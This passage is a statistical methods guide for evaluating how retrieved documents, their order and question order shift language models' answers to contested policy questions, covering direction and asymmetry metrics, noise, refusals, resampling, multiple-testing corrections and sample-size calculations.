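Question order can have a very large effect on answers. Kim and Cho had Gemini answer 36 questions in a single reply as each of 1,141 simulated Koreans, three times in a fixed order and once in random order. The share of streaming users who said they watched short videos was 33.4% in the first fixed-order run and 60.1% in random order, compared with 69.8% in the national survey. In this sample, the fixed order accounted for about three quarters of the gap between the first run and the survey. Kim and Cho suspect the fixed order lowered the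 figure partly because the question came right after others about streaming and YouTube.

Some models are much more sensitive to question order than others. *CAPE* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave stable personality profiles whatever the order of the questions. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed markedly, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. Putting all the questions in one prompt can also change the answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored a business proposal on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in one. Many of the scores differed significantly between the two methods, though usually not by much.

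Six questions need only six sequences, because a single Williams square works for an even number of questions. Asking the last question in each sequence twice gives what *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls a strongly balanced design, in which each question follows itself as often as it follows any other question. The repeat measures how often a language model changes its answer when asked again.

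Successive answers can correlate without carry-over, since a model that supports cycle lanes would probably support a car ban anyway. Kang's method solves this problem by writing each possible first answer into the conversation, so that the researcher controls the previous answer. Kang keeps each question and answer as a separate turn because merging them into one message would change the roles the model sees and possibly its answers.

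### Direction and asymmetry

Once the runs are complete, two numbers describe the effect of the documents:

D = (p_pro − p_con) / 2

A = (p_pro + p_con) / 2 − p₀

The direction, D, is the directional part from the experiments with matched moral cues, and the asymmetry, A, is the common part, both applied here to documents. A negative D therefore means contrast.

Suppose that support for the car ban is .50 without documents, .68 with supporting documents and .44 with opposing ones. Then

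D = (.68 − .44) / 2 = .12

A = (.68 + .44) / 2 − .50 = .06

The documents move the answers 12 points toward the position they support, and the answers also rise by 6 points whichever kind of document is used. Testing only supporting documents would therefore have shown a rise of 18 points, and testing only opposing documents a fall of 6. If the two results were swapped, with .44 after supporting documents and .68 after opposing ones, A would still be .06 but D would be −.12.

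A is harder to interpret than D. The 6 points could arise because the supporting documents made a better case, the model says "yes" more often after reading anything, or the model is more open to arguments for the ban. If irrelevant documents also raise support by 6 points, the amount of text is the likely cause. If the model tends to say "yes", A should change sign when the question asks about keeping cars in the centre. If neither explanation holds, the human ratings of persuasiveness become important, because comparing the arms cannot distinguish strong documents from a receptive model.

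A model's answers without documents predict A poorly. In a regression by Blandfort and colleagues, the strength of a model's initial preference explained only 7% to 12% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry within each of their three tests.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better basis for calculating D and A when support is close to 0% or 100%. Blandfort and colleagues first add half an answer to each count, because log-odds are undefined when every answer is the same.

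### Noise, saturation and refusals

The researcher should run the arm without documents twice to measure how much results vary between identical runs. Kim and Cho's three fixed-order runs differed by up to 2.8 percentage points, so they hesitated over a statistically significant rise in use of the metaverse, from 1.6% to 3.3%, under random order. Judging that rise against a 2.8-point difference was probably too strict, because rare answers vary less than common ones. The first two fixed-order runs differed by only 0.3 points on that question, so the researcher should estimate noise separately for each question.

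Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise. At that setting the model always picks its most likely answer, which rounds every probability to 0 or 1. A rise in support from 55% to 75% would disappear, and a rise from 45% to 55% would look like a complete reversal. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding triples the variance between questions. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical output. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. An evaluation meant to learn about a product should use the product's own temperature.

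A pilot can show whether the answers vary enough to measure. Kang's rule for spotting saturated answers needs the model's probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. Repeated sampling is a weak substitute, because twenty identical answers are still compatible with a 14% chance of the other answer. It takes about 300 identical answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the chance is below 1%. Saturated questions can stay in the experiment, but the researcher should report them separately and add more closely balanced questions, such as one about a ban that applies only at weekends.

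Refusals should be recorded separately in the results. Suppose that without documents the model supports the ban in 50 of 100 runs and opposes it in the other 50. With documents, it refuses in 20 of the runs where it would have opposed the ban and otherwise answers as before. Support among the valid answers rises from 50% to 62.5%, although no run has switched to supporting the ban. Counting all 20 refusals as opposition gives 50% support, and counting them all as support gives 70%. If a conclusion holds under both counts, refusals can't have caused it. Yang and colleagues did a similar check, counting refusals as opposing, neutral and supporting in turn, and their remedy reduced the lean each time.

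### Testing the result

Questions on the same topic tend to give similar results, so five questions about car bans provide less evidence than five about unrelated policies. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole topics, which means drawing 42 topics at random from the original 42, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. After thousands of these draws, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Ignoring such groups can make a result look much more precise than it is. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when the grouping was taken into account.

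Resampling works best with many topics. According to Didenko and colleagues, about 50 groups is a common minimum for this kind of calculation, and the intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer.

A mixed regression can estimate several effects together:

log-odds of support = β₀ + β₁ × stance + β₂ × position + β₃ × previous answer + topic + question

Stance is +1 for supporting documents, −1 for opposing ones and 0 in the other arms. Position applies only to the balanced arm, where it is +1 if the first document supports the ban, −1 if it opposes the ban and 0 if it is neutral. The previous answer is +1 or −1 in a sequence and 0 in a fresh session. The last two terms give each topic and question its own starting level. The effect of stance should also be allowed to vary by topic, because a model's answers may be harder to shift on abortion than on parking.

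β₁ is roughly D on the log-odds scale, and an extra term that equals 1 in both slanted arms gives the counterpart of A. β₃ measures carry-over only if the researcher has chosen the previous answers, as in Kang's method. Otherwise it partly reflects the model's existing opinions.

This regression assumes that answers are equally similar within every topic. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking the result against Miller's clustered errors, which don't need that assumption. If the two disagree, some topics probably contain near-copies of the same question.

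Testing many topics separately creates false alarms. With 42 topics and a 5% threshold, about two will look significant even if the documents have no effect. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with .05/42, the next with .05/41 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It suits testing a few main claims. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a broad search for sensitive topics. When Blandfort and colleagues applied it to initially neutral conditions, the share with a significant asymmetry fell from 44.4% to 43.0% on triage and from 39.3% to 28.6% on BBQ.

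The correction has to include every comparison the researcher made. *evalci* (2026) describes software that enforces this by testing all pairs of models instead of only those an analyst picks. An even simpler option is to name one main result in advance, such as D across all topics, and treat the rest as exploratory.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller's formula, for answers that are all independent, becomes

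n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 answers per arm

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%. Detecting a shift half as large, 2.5 points, would require four times as many answers.

Detecting D takes fewer answers than detecting A, because D compares two arms that move apart, while A also depends on the arm without documents. A D of .05 takes about 390 answers per arm to detect, and an A of .05 takes about 1,180. With 400 independent answers per arm, the standard errors in the car-ban example would be about .017 for D and .030 for A. The D of .12 would be clearly above zero, but the 95% interval for the A of .06 would run from almost zero to .12. An evaluation large enough to detect assimilation can therefore be too small to give a useful estimate of asymmetry.

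Repeated answers to one question count for less, because they reveal more about that question and nothing about others. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If support varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, ρ is one third. Asking 157 questions ten times each gives 1,570 answers, but the design effect is 4, so they estimate average support about as precisely as 390 independent answers would. *GYROval* is an extreme case, with 225 items and 30 nearly identical answers to each. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

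The loss is smaller when the same questions appear in every arm, because differences between questions largely cancel out. Suppose that support varies across questions as before and that the two arms' levels of support correlate at 0.9. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, the researcher would then need about 1,100 questions with one answer each, or 157 with ten. At a correlation of 0.5, the researcher would need about 370 questions with ten answers each. The researcher can estimate the correlation with a pilot.

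Repeats are more useful when each has a different layout. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison at equal cost in which GPT-4's judgements agreed with human ones 62.5% of the time when part of the budget went on different option orders, and 60.9% when all of it went on repeats. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%. These gains are modest but add no cost. In the car-ban design, each question's ten answers already use ten different document orders. With 210 questions, five arms and a second run without documents, the fresh sessions require 12,600 answers.

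### An average that no user sees

Testing the deployed order is better for judging a product, because no product shuffles its documents and averages the answers. If support for the ban is 90% when a supporting document comes first and 30% when an opposing one does, the average of 60% may not match what any user sees. But a result from one order can't show whether the content of the documents or their arrangement produced the answer, and it may no longer hold after the next update to the search system. Averaging over orders is therefore better for comparing models or testing theories.

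The researcher should report the average across orders, the result in the deployed order, and the spread between orders. The deployed order is the retriever's own ranking, which is rarely neutral. If the retriever tends to rank supporting documents higher, the balanced arm's result in the deployed order will differ from its average across orders, and users will get the deployed-order result.

How much order matters depends on the model and the documents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one document that contained the answer at five different positions among 20. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions averaged 2.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.0 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Models that reason at length were also nearly unaffected by the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice tests. For strong models and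 factual questions, testing the effect of order may hardly be worth the effort.

Contested questions are different because the documents disagree. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two conflicting documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of models' answers to biomedical questions. One newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, had nearly the same average accuracy in both orders. Order also affects free text. According to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), models' summaries of several news articles resembled the first article most.

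Li and colleagues measure spread as the best result minus the worst. This is easy to understand, but chance alone makes the spread grow as the number of orders increases. If the model chose every answer by coin toss, the highest and lowest levels of support across ten orders, with 210 answers in each, would still differ by about 11 percentage points on average. To check whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce, the researcher can randomly reassign the order labels among each question's answers many times and compare the observed gap with the gaps in the reshuffled data.

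The arm without documents is a reference point for measuring shifts, but it is not a more authentic measure of the model's opinions than the other arms. Trhlik and colleagues found that a neutral prompt produced a distinct pattern of preferences, not an average of the patterns in other contexts.

### What shuffling cannot fix

Randomisation breaks the link between a document's stance and its position, and between an answer's content and its letter, so on average neither position nor letter can create a false effect of stance. It doesn't correct flaws that are present in every order, such as a leading question, weak opposing documents or an unusual choice of topics. Separating persuasion from obedience to the prompt requires varying the instructions as well.

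Opposite effects on different topics can also leave the overall D near zero. Plotting D for each topic would reveal them, although each estimate would be much less certain than the overall figure.

Shuffling has a further limit when the system is an agent, because moving the results of a second search ahead of the first creates a history that could never have happened. The researcher can safely shuffle pages within one list of results. To test the order of whole searches, it is better to change the ranking at the start and let the agent run again, as Xiao and colleagues did. The agent may then find different documents, so this test measures the combined effect of the order and of what the agent went on to read.
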